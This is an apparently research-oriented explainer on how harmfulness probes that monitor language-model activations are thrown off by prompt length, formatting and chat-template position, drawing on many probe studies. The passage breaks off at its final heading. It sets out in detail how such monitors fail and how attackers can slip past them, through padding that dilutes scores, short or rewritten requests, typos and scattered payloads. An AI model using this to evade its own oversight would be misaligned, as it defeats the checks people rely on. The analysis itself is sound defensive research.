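# Prompt length, formatting and chat-template position as nuisance variables in harmfulness probes

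## How a harmfulness probe scores a prompt

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, to score how likely the prompt is to ask for something harmful. Developers use these probes as monitors. When the score is high, the system can block the request or send it to a slower, more careful check before the user gets an answer. Besides the content of the request, the activations reflect how long the prompt is, whether it contains markdown or code, whether a system prompt comes first, and where the request sits in the markup that chat software puts around a conversation. These properties are nuisance variables because they can change without changing whether the request is harmful. A probe that relies on any of them will miss some harmful prompts and flag some harmless ones.

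The main advantage of probes is their low cost. Checking every prompt with a second language model is expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) puts the extra inference cost at about 25% when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku filters for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway, so it adds only a small sum at the end. In the paper's tests, probes did about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, but the tests didn't include attacks aimed at the probes, so the comparison may favor them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for detecting misuse now run in user-facing versions of Gemini, Google's main language model. In that study, which covers requests for help with cyberattacks,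 the best probes roughly matched a prompted Gemini model at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to every token's vector. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for token t at layer l as

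h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The attention term, Attn, brings in information from token t and the tokens before it. The MLP term comes from a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately. The result, h(t, l), is the activation, the vector the model computes for token t at layer l. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many probe studies use, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. A 200-token prompt therefore produces 6,400 activations, and a probe builder must choose which of them to use.

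In these models, a token's activation depends on the token itself and the text before it, but not on anything after it. Many probes therefore read near the end of the prompt, where the activation can draw on the whole text. The same token can also have different activations in different prompts. For example, if a question is placed after a 5,000-word document, the question mark at its end will have a different activation than if the question appeared alone, because attention also draws on the document.

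### From an activation to a score

The simplest probe takes a single activation h, from one layer and one token, and computes

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with as many entries as h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With three entries instead of 4,096, an activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.2 give 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the prompt. Many probes also map the score to the range from 0 to 1 so that it looks like a probability, but this doesn't change how prompts rank. The readout position is the position of the token whose activation the probe uses.

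Training on labelled prompts sets the values of w and b. A standard method, logistic regression, adjusts them so that harmful examples tend to score high and benign ones low. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes this way on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious, using the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The "malicious" label is broader than "harmful" because it covers prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in an email or web page for the model to find, as well as plain harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusal training). Much of the evidence on probe failures comes from mixed labels like this one.

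Because w stays fixed after training, an edit to the prompt that changes the activation from h to h′ changes the score by exactly w·(h′ − h). A longer preamble or a stray code block therefore changes the score whenever it moves the activation along w, and the probe cannot distinguish this from a real change in what the user wants.

Other probes combine information from many tokens instead of using one, which is called pooling. They might average the activations over the whole prompt and score the average, or score each token and keep the highest score. Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight more heavily. Kramár and colleagues found that existing designs had difficulty with the shift from short to long prompts.

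### The prompt as the model receives it

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps the conversation in a chat template, a fixed markup that joins the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's turns and the model's turns into one sequence of tokens. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a Llama 3 prompt may contain one system message and several alternating turns, but it always ends with the last user message followed by a header for the assistant. The table breaks down a short example from Meta for Llama 3.1, with the special markers described in words and two lines of dates left out of the system text. The last column counts tokens back from the end of the prompt.

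| Piece, in order | What it holds | Place from the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of prompt | one marker | |
| System header | the role name "system" between two header markers | |
| System text | "You are a helpful assistant" | |
| End of system turn | the end-of-turn marker | |
| User header | the role name "user" between two header markers | |
| User's message | "What is the capital of France?" | the question mark, the last user token, is −6 |
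| End of user turn | the end-of-turn marker | −5, post-instruction |
| Assistant header | a marker that opens the header | −4, post-instruction |
| | the role name "assistant" | −3, post-instruction |
| | a marker that closes the header | −2, post-instruction |
| | two line breaks | −1, post-instruction |

The post-instruction tokens are the template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. They are the same for every prompt in a given template, but their activations differ between prompts because attention carries information from the user's message into them. Other model families use other markers, so "the last token" is a different symbol in Llama 2 or Qwen2.

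Fomin describes the probe as reading the last token of the user's message, and that token is the end-of-turn marker at −5. Zhao and colleagues count the same marker as a post-instruction token, because they define these as all the special tokens after the instruction. Their last instruction token is therefore one token earlier. This difference can matter, since they find that models mainly encode harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last post-instruction token.

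### Counting the errors

A probe's miss rate is the share of harmful prompts it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of benign prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so neither rate means much without the other.

False alarms are usually the main constraint on a deployed monitor, because harmful prompts are rare. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate flags roughly 10,000 harmless prompts and at most 100 harmful ones. To account for this, Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors on a separate set of validation prompts. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question that resembles an attack 2.

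The usual measure that doesn't depend on a threshold is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A stricter measure is detection at 1% false alarms, the share of harmful prompts the probe catches when the threshold flags 1% of the benign ones. David and Fomin (2026) report both in *Prompted to Discriminate* and treat the 1% figure as the operating point of a real guardrail.

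A format change can sharply reduce detection at a fixed false alarm rate while barely changing AUC. Suppose a probe scores 100 benign and 100 harmful prompts. Of the benign prompts, 97 score below 4.5, two score 4.95 and one scores 6. All the harmful prompts score 7. With a threshold of 5, the probe flags one benign prompt and every harmful one, so AUC is 1.0 and detection at 1% false alarms is 100%. If a format change then lowers 12 of the harmful prompts to 4.9, each of them still outranks 97 benign prompts and falls below only three. That puts 36 of the 10,000 pairs in the wrong order, so AUC drops only to 0.9964. But the probe now misses all 12, and detection drops to 88%. Lowering the threshold to 4.8 would catch them but raise the number of false alarms from one to three.

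A uniform shift in scores doesn't change AUC. If all 200 scores fall by 3, the ranking is intact and AUC is still 1.0, but the old threshold of 5 no longer flags any prompts. Moving the threshold to 2 fixes this, but only because every prompt shifted by the same amount. If only the long prompts shift, or only those containing code, no single threshold will fix the errors.

Real probes show the same pattern. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added typing errors to each prompt, changing 3.3 characters on average, and scored the prompts with a single-position probe on Llama-3.1-8B. AUC fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925, but detection at 1% false alarms fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. At 5% false alarms, detection fell by only 2.8 points. Resetting the threshold could not restore the original performance, so at least part of the loss came from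 changes in how the probe ranked the prompts, as with the 12 prompts in the example above.

Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate depends on very few prompts. In a test with 1,000 benign examples, the ten highest-scoring ones set the threshold, and a handful of odd or mislabelled prompts among them can shift the result by several points. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues considered detection at any single false-alarm rate too noisy. They also considered ordinary AUC too insensitive, so they used the area under the curve for false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale.

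### Familiar prompts and unfamiliar ones

All of these measures also depend on where the test prompts come from. In an in-distribution test, the training and test prompts come from the same sources. The common version is five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the data, splits it into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. In each round, no prompt appears in both the training and test sets, but prompts from every dataset appear in both.

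A leave-one-dataset-out test removes a whole dataset from training, tests the probe on it alone, and repeats this for every dataset. Fomin ran both kinds of test on the same data. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out, and across four models the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The gap is larger still at low false-alarm rates. On a bigger collection of 29 datasets, David and colleagues' typo-free probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at 1% false alarms in cross-validation. On seven left-out datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, it caught 38.9%, even with the threshold reset for each one.

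This is partly because of how researchers assemble these benchmarks. Several of Fomin's datasets are entirely malicious and several entirely benign, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they come from. Leaving a dataset out of training removes this shortcut. The results then vary a lot by dataset, even at the same threshold. The probe flagged 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that dataset was left out, and 42.8% of those in HarmBench when that one was. On benign text, it falsely flagged 0.4% of the general instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the emails in the Enron corpus.

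Leave-one-dataset-out results should be compared with care, because papers compute them differently. AUC needs both harmful and benign prompts, so a dataset with only one kind has no AUC of its own. Fomin pools the scores from all the left-out datasets, although each dataset's scores come from a differently trained probe. David and Fomin instead rank each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared set of benign prompts. Fomin also cautions that leave-one-dataset-out tests measure a static change of source, and that an attacker who adapts to the probe could reduce its performance more. A left-out dataset differs from the others in many ways at once, including topic, attack style, length and layout, so a drop in score does not by itself show which difference caused it.

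## How length, format or position can become part of a probe's score

Researchers have to decide which differences between two sets of prompts should not affect a probe's score before they can find out which difference lowered its performance.

### What makes a property a nuisance variable

Given a rule that labels every prompt harmful or benign, a property of prompts, such as the number of tokens, is a nuisance variable if an edit can change it without changing the label. For example, adding three paragraphs of small talk before a request for a bomb recipe changes the prompt's length, and putting a cooking question in a code block changes its format, but neither edit changes the label.

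Whether prompt length is a nuisance variable depends on the edit that changes it and on what the label records. Some jailbreaks work because they are long. An attacker can fill a prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers dangerous questions, then put a real question at the end and hope that the model continues the pattern. Cutting the prompt down to that last question may make the attack fail, but the question still asks for the same thing. So length is a nuisance variable if the label records what the user wants, but not if it records whether the attack works. Many attack datasets use the first kind of label. For example, *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis* (Kawasaki, Davis and Abbas, 2024) counts a prompt as an attack whether or not it succeeds.

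With code, the format can be part of the harm. If a user pastes in working malware and asks the model to fix a bug, the code block markers are a nuisance variable, because deleting them leaves the malware intact. But the code itself is not a nuisance variable, because replacing it with a one-sentence description of what the program does would remove the malware.

A system prompt can change the label by changing what the user is allowed to ask for. Mosscap, one of the datasets in Fomin's collection, consists of attempts to extract a password that the system prompt gives the model and forbids it to reveal. "What is the password?" is an attack under that system prompt and merely an odd question without it. Swapping "You are a helpful assistant" for "You are a friendly assistant" does not change the label, so that edit does vary a nuisance variable.

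### Confounds, spurious cues and distribution shift

A nuisance variable is a confound in a dataset if it is correlated with the label there. For example, length is a confound in a training set whose harmful prompts average 500 tokens and whose benign prompts average 50, regardless of what anyone later trains on the data. The variable is a spurious cue for a probe if the probe's score changes with it because of that correlation in the training data.

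A distribution shift, a difference between the training and test prompts, can cause errors without any confound. Suppose every training prompt, harmful or benign, has 50 tokens. The probe can't learn that length predicts harm, but a 5,000-token prompt may still produce activations unlike any in training, and then its score is more or less arbitrary.

It can be hard to tell a cue from a shift by looking at the errors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't transfer to another, which a plain shift could explain. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, which looks more like a cue because it suggests that the probes had learned to associate certain words with harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found false-alarm rates of 40% to 80%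 on prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

### A correlation learned in training

A small example shows how a probe picks up a cue and why that is a problem. Let x measure the content of a prompt and z the logarithm of its length. In the training data, both average +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for benign ones. Within each class, x and z are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1.

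For a single feature, the log ratio of the harmful density to the benign density is ((x+1)² − (x−1)²)/2 = 2x. The log ratios of independent features add, so with equally many harmful and benign prompts the log-odds of harm are 2x + 2z. The best linear probe therefore weights content and length equally and flags a prompt when x + z is above 0. For harmful prompts, x + z has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the probe misses 7.9% of them. It wrongly flags the same share of benign prompts. A probe that uses content alone misclassifies 15.9% of prompts.

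Now change the lengths and keep both probes as they are.

| Test prompts | Errors using content and length | Errors using content alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful long, benign short, as in training | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Both classes of average length (mean 0) | 24.0% | 15.9% |
| Harmful short, benign long | 50% | 15.9% |

In the last row, content and length cancel out. A short harmful prompt has an expected score of 1 − 1 = 0, so the probe misses half of the short harmful prompts and flags half of the long benign ones. In the middle row, length doesn't push scores in the wrong direction, but it still adds noise, and the probe does worse than if it had never used length.

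Training produces this probe because nothing in the labels rules out using length. Logistic regression puts weight on anything that improves the fit, and a probe without length would make twice as many training errors. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't prevent this, since two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. A held-out test from the same sources doesn't reveal the problem. Even if 10% of the test prompts reverse the pattern, the probe that uses length gets 12.1% wrong and looks better than the one that doesn't. The two probes have equal error rates when about 19% of prompts reverse it.

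A probe can use length if some direction in activation space varies with it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) measures this kind of learning in a related type of probe, which looks for injected instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an AI agent reads. The tests use AgentDojo, a simulation of tasks such as banking and travel booking. In the standard evaluation, the positive examples are moments right after the agent has read injected text, and the negative examples are other moments in the same conversations. A classifier given only seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text lengths, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86.

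To check whether the probes used this confound in the data as a cue, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection, and with a "look-alike", a harmless notice formatted like the attack. In applications seen in training, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes at the default threshold. They had also learned something about injections, because they still ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUC of 0.87.

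The most convincing evidence for the learned route comes from changing only the training data. Adding twins as benign examples cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but on look-alikes only from 96% to 89%. Adding look-alikes instead cut false alarms on look-alikes to 12% and on twins to 37%. Each addition mostly removed the cue it targeted, which would be surprising if the probes hadn't learned these cues from the data. It is less clear how far this carries over to harmfulness probes. In AgentDojo, injections come at predictable moments and usually make the text longer, and Kale and Vishwanath point out that real traffic may not share these patterns.

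### The arithmetic of pooling

Length can also enter the score through pooling, even if the training data are perfectly balanced. Kawasaki and colleagues average each layer's activations over all tokens, so every prompt yields a vector of the same size, but the average still depends on how many tokens go into it. For a linear probe, the score of the average activation is the average of the token scores. For example, a harmful request of 20 tokens that score 3 each has a score of 3 on its own. Adding 180 tokens of wrapper that score −1 each lowers the score to (20 × 3 − 180 × 1)/200 = −0.6, so the request falls below a threshold of 0 and is no longer flagged.

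A probe that keeps the highest token score is more likely to flag a benign prompt by chance as the prompt gets longer. If each benign token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, the probe flags 1% of benign prompts with 100 tokens and 9.5% of those with 1,000. Real tokens aren't independent, so the rate would rise more slowly. Attention pooling can in principle keep a long prompt from diluting the request's contribution to the score by putting nearly all its weight on the request, but a long prompt also has many more tokens that could draw weight away from it.

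### A changed activation at the readout position

A probe that reads a single token does no pooling, but additional text still changes that token's activation. The change might come from the text's meaning, its length, or its position next to the readout token. David and Fomin separated these explanations when they added a reminder at the end of prompts. Their suffixes share the same opening words and have controlled lengths. The main one, a 29-token reminder about the user's intent, has a content-free counterpart of the same length, so a difference between their effects can't come from length or the mere presence of a suffix.

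Larger probes mostly didn't cope better with such changes in *Before the Last Token* (2026), which studies jailbreaks that probes at the final prompt token miss. When the probe's width went from 64 to 1,024, detection rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% for Mistral, but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo3. The paper also compared four directions in activation space with those the probe uses, and the direction for missed jailbreaks overlapped least. So the final token might well carry information about these jailbreaks that the probe didn't learn to use from its training data.

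### How much the datasets differ

The strength and even the sign of a length confound depend on which datasets a researcher combines. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of jailbreak methods, reports that plain forbidden questions average 14.78 tokens. Automated methods that start from human-written jailbreaks, such as AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, average more than 300 tokens, about 20 times as many. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts that people shared online, found that they averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the average for regular prompts, which puts regular prompts at about 370. The jailbreak prompts also tended to get longer from month to month.

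Plain harmful questions are much shorter than regular prompts, and jailbreaks are longer, though the figures come from different collections and aren't strictly comparable. A probe trained on plain harmful questions and regular prompts could learn that short means harmful, while one trained on jailbreaks and regular prompts could learn that long means harmful. Benign data vary just as widely in length. One of the benign sets in *MoJE* (2024), a paper on simple jailbreak classifiers, holds 2,000 conversations of about ten turns each, some of them over 1,000 tokens long.

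Kawasaki and colleagues tested whether their classifier relied on prompt length. They paired benign prompts from OpenOrca, a set of general instructions, with attacks from JailbreakV-28K and from HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition. The longest OpenOrca prompt was about 18 times as long as the longest JailbreakV-28K attack, while the longest HackAPrompt attack was about 17 times as long as the longest OpenOrca prompt. When they kept only prompts within a fixed range of lengths and retrained, accuracy stayed at about 0.999, and they concluded that the classifier wasn't using length as a proxy. I'd conclude only that it didn't need prompts of extreme length, since two classes can have different typical lengths within the same range.

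Other evidence also suggests that length isn't always a useful cue. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a classifier that used only prompt length had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.62 on every test set, including one of encoded attacks that were five times longer.

The published figures are much better for length than for markdown or system prompts, where the best evidence is how researchers construct the datasets. In Fomin's collection, the Mosscap and LLMail prompts are all malicious. The more than 10,000 Mosscap prompts share one system prompt, and each LLMail prompt has a subject line followed by a body. A classifier trained on the activations identified a prompt's source dataset 89.1% of the time.

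Email layout may explain part of the high false-alarm rate on Enron emails. When Fomin left Enron out of training, the remaining emails came largely from attack datasets, so an email layout would have predicted the "malicious" label.

### What a nearly untrained model can separate

If surface differences between datasets are this large, a probe might separate them even if the model understands nothing. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi built probes from 39 snapshots of Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, from the start of its training to the finished version. At each snapshot, they averaged the activations of harmful prompts from BeaverTails and of harmless ones from Alpaca, and used the difference between the averages as the probe's weights. Even at the earliest snapshots, close to random initialisation, the probe's AUC was about 0.9 or higher.

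A linear probe can score well even on an untrained model, because the model still gives every token its own vector, so different words lead to different activations. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, AUC at the early snapshots fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8. On benign rewrites of harmful prompts from Wang and colleagues, AUC for the untrained model was about 0.5 to 0.7.

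Wang and colleagues trained probes on the first-layer activations of finished models, which have done almost no processing by that point, and got 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar data. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly exceeded 95%. Kawasaki and colleagues found that a classifier on activations from before the first layer did as well as those on later layers, except on WildJailbreak, where harmful and benign prompts share a role-playing style. Their classifiers also missed between 72% and 89% of attacks of a type withheld from training.

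So a high AUC on familiar data is weak evidence that a probe detects harmfulness. The result doesn't isolate the effect of length or format, though. The rewriting instructions asked for harmful prompts of about the same average length as before, so the large drop probably comes from vocabulary. Differences in length, punctuation or sentence structure could have survived the rewriting and might account for some of the remaining signal.

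A probe on a finished model may not rely on the same surface features. AUC on the rewritten prompts returned to high values by the end of training, which suggests that the trained model represents something beyond the words. Linear probes also don't separate every set of labels this easily. A probe for true and false statements, built the same way, started much lower, and probes trained on shuffled harmfulness labels averaged 0.51.

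### Whether length is legitimate evidence

A probe that uses length may not be making a mistake. If attacks are longer than ordinary prompts, length is evidence, and in the two-feature example ignoring it doubles the error rate. Length may also be useful against an attacker who knows the probe uses it. Many older jailbreaks need hundreds of tokens for their role-play setup, so a monitor that gives long prompts higher scores makes these jailbreaks harder to use.

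However, attackers control the correlation between prompt length and harmfulness and can change it. Some jailbreak methods in *JailbreakRadar* produce fairly short prompts, and translating the request into Zulu takes only about 38 tokens on average. Attackers also pay for tokens, so they have a reason to keep prompts short even without a probe to evade. In the example, an attacker who switches from long to short prompts raises the miss rate from 7.9% to 50% without knowing the probe's weights. The 19% break-even point offers little reassurance, because an attacker can make all of the harmful prompts short.

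False alarms caused by length affect people with long documents or long conversations. If 90% of harmful prompts but only 10% of benign ones are long, knowing that a prompt is long raises the odds that it is harmful ninefold. But if only 100 in a million prompts are harmful, 99.9% of long prompts are still harmless.

Whether a probe should treat length as evidence depends on whether attackers can easily shorten their prompts. For most harmful requests it seems they can, because the plain question is the shortest version. Attacks that only work when they are long, such as those with hundreds of invented exchanges, can't be shortened, so length is good evidence for a monitor of those attacks. Even then, it would probably be better to count the tokens and apply a separate rule to long prompts. The developer can adjust such a rule or switch it off, while a length cue inside the probe's weights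 affects every score and is hard to isolate.

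## Prompt length

Longer prompts dilute the harmful signal under mean pooling and give max pooling more chances to produce a false positive. The size of each error depends on the pooling formula.

### Pooling formulas as prompts get longer

Write h_j for the activation of token j in a prompt of n tokens, and s_j = w·h_j for that token's score. The constant b only shifts the threshold, so the formulas below omit it. A mean-pooled linear probe computes

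score = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

Suppose a probe averages its token scores, and a prompt of n tokens contains a 20-token harmful request that scores +4 per token, while every other token scores −1. The mean is (80 − (n − 20))/n = (100 − n)/n. This is negative past 100 tokens, so with a threshold of 0 the probe stops flagging the request. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because a benign prompt in this example scores −1, only 100/n below the harmful one. That difference is 0.1 at 1,000 tokens and about 0.0001 at 900,000, and the scores of real benign prompts would vary by far more than that.

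Cunningham and colleagues proposed the exponential-moving-average (EMA) probe as a remedy. It has the same training as a mean probe, but at test time it goes through the token scores in order and keeps a running average:

e_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·e_(j−1), with e_0 = 0 and α = 0.5

score = the largest e_j

The four latest tokens carry 94% of the weight in the average. After a long benign stretch, the average is −1. The first token of the harmful request raises it to 1.5, and by the end of the request it is almost exactly 4, whether the prompt has 200 tokens or 900,000. But a single benign token that scores +4 also raises the average to 1.5, which is enough to flag the prompt.

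In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on requests about biological weapons, the mean probe did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the monitored model. The EMA probe performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much. Since the two probes share their training, the gap between them comes from the scoring step.

In the attention probe that Kramár and colleagues use, a small neural network first turns each activation into a shorter vector y_j. The probe then has several heads, each with its own query vector q and value vector v, and adds up their scores:

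score of one head = Σ_j exp(q·y_j)·(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

Suppose the values v·y_j are again +4 for the request and −1 for everything else, and q·y_j is higher for the request's tokens by a margin a. The request then gets a share 20e^a / (20e^a + n − 20) of the weight, and the score is positive if that share is above 20%. This takes a margin of 2.5 at 1,000 tokens and 9.3 at 900,000. A margin of 4 is enough for short prompts but fails beyond about 4,400 tokens, and training on short prompts gives the margin little reason to grow much larger than they require. A false positive is also possible if some benign token has both a very high weight and a high value, and a long prompt is more likely to contain such a token.

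The per-head maximum, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, does away with the weights:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

In a probe that takes the maximum over tokens, each head contributes only its highest-scoring token, so benign text can't dilute the request. Text after the request can't lower the score, because later tokens leave earlier activations unchanged. However, false alarms become more common as prompts get longer. If each benign token exceeds the threshold with probability 0.00001, independently of the others, the probe flags a fraction 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n of benign prompts with n tokens. That is 1.0% at 1,000 tokens, 63% at 100,000 and 99.99% at 900,000.

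Correlation between tokens lowers these figures, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and high scores tend to come in runs. If tokens rise and fall in blocks of ten, a 900,000-token prompt has only 90,000 independent chances of a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate falls to 59%. Prompts also differ in how likely they are to set off the probe. Suppose one benign prompt in ten contains text that sets it off with a probability of 0.0001 per token, and the rest never do. At 1,000 tokens the rate is still about 1%, but at 900,000 it levels off at 10%. The rate on short prompts is therefore about the same whether the risk is concentrated in a few prompts or spread evenly, but the rate on long prompts is very different, so a developer has to measure it directly.

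The maximum-of-rolling-means probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average inside every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one:

m_t = Σ_j a_j·v_j / Σ_j a_j, over the ten tokens that end at t

score = the largest m_t

Here a_j is a token's attention weight and v_j its value. A 20-token request fills at least one window completely, so it still scores +4 at any prompt length. With equal weights, a window with one stray benign token at +4 and nine tokens at −1 averages −0.5 and raises no alarm. The stray token can still raise one if it has most of the weight in its window. The number of windows grows with n, so false alarms should rise with length here too, but from a lower starting point.

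### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues tested these designs in January 2026 on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training mixture contains 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short cyberattack requests (fewer than 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 benign prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. It contains no long prompts. For most designs, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation prompts.

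The threshold came from the same validation prompts, which are all short. The benign ones include no coding requests, while the benign test prompts are all coding requests. So the threshold was applied without adjustment to prompts of a new length and a new subject.

To build the long benign prompts, Kramár and colleagues took coding requests from the short benign test set and asked Gemini to recall related GitHub repositories. They kept the repositories with permissive licences and added their code before or after the request until the prompt was nearly as long as Gemini allows. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. They removed every long attack whose underlying request also appeared in the training data, which eliminated most of them.

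They report one miss rate for all three placements, so the study doesn't show whether a request at the start of a long prompt is harder to catch than one at the end. Every attack also contains its request in one piece, which suits designs that look for a peak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question across small functions in a codebase and told the model to reassemble it. No ten-token window contains the whole question, although the instruction to reassemble it might still raise the score.

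The table gives the main results. The last row is a language model that reads the prompt and answers whether it is an attack.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long benign flagged | Short attacks missed | Short benign flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, linear | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 1.05% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 0.3% |
| Exponential moving average, linear | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.01% |
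| Attention training, MultiMax scoring | 0.0% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 1.88% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 1.12% |
| Rolling means (selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% |
| Attention, long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 0.3% |

On short prompts, the probes differ by about five points in misses and less than two in false alarms. A developer could not tell from these results that one probe will miss nearly every long attack and another will flag most long benign prompts. The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 1.12% of the short coding requests and 82.14% of the long prompts built from them. The probes in the second and fourth rows were both trained with attention pooling. Switching to the maximum at test time reduced misses from 87.88% to zero but raised false alarms from zero to 43.97%.

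The miss rates come from few prompts. One appendix table lists 1,718 long attacks for testing, and another passage gives 436 after overlapping requests were removed. But the published rates, apart from that of the long-trained attention probe, are multiples of 1/231 (87.88% is 203 out of 231), so the test set probably contained 231 long attacks. If so, the selected probe missed seven of them and the moving-average probe missed four, a small difference, and a rate of 0.0% is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.3%. Kramár and colleagues evaluated the long-trained probe separately, so small gaps between it and the others mean little.

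Their explanation of why the attention probe fails doesn't match their results. When they introduce MultiMax, they write that attention weighting over-triggers on long contexts, which would mean false alarms. But the attention probe flagged none of the long benign prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks. Under a second threshold rule, which weights a missed attack 1 instead of 5, it missed 92.21% and again flagged no long benign prompts. The results are more credible than the explanation, because dilution would produce them and because the same passage recommends MultiMax as a way to prevent dilution. The probes that over-trigger are the ones that take a plain maximum.

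The second rule also shows how much the results depend on the threshold. It cut the 20-head MultiMax probe's false alarms on long prompts from 82.14% to 23.40% and raised its misses there only to 0.87%, but it also raised its misses on known jailbreaks from 7.61% to 57.39%. The selected probe's long-prompt misses rose from 3.03% to 9.96%, while its false alarms fell from 1.23% to 0.37%. Some of these changes may come from selecting a different one of the 100 trained probes, since the rule also affects that choice.

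The ranking of probe designs looks different when prompt length doesn't change between training and testing. Kramár and colleagues also ran most of the designs on ordinary classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and drew the training and test prompts from the same sources. The ten-head attention probe had a median AUC of 0.983 on these tasks, against 0.978 to 0.979 for the rolling-means probes. The advantage of windows and maxima seems to be that they cope better with prompts unlike those in training.

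### Results on multi-turn attacks, jailbreaks and rewritten requests

The study has three more kinds of attack. The multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations that begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns, and their benign counterparts discuss security without becoming malicious. The jailbreaks apply known templates and suffixes to the short attacks in the test set. For the adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as part of a story, and an automated check confirmed that the model's answer was still harmful.

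| Monitor | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn benign flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Adaptive attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, linear | 63.32% | 8.20% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention | 35.91% | 3.28% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Exponential moving average, linear | 5.41% | 75.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention training, MultiMax scoring | 2.70% | 70.49% | 0.8% | 3.94% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 20.85% | 9.84% | 7.61% | 38.52% |
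| Rolling means (selected probe) | 26.25% | 11.48% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Attention, long prompts in training | 29.34% | 4.92% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 13.51% | 19.67% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

Handling long prompts well did not help the selected probe catch adaptive attacks. It missed 42.46% of them, about the same as the plain attention probe, so the rewritten stories defeat probes for some reason other than length. The moving-average probe and the attention probe with MultiMax scoring missed fewer attacks, but they also flagged more than 70% of the benign security conversations, so they probably catch more attacks mainly because they flag more of everything.

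### Training on long prompts

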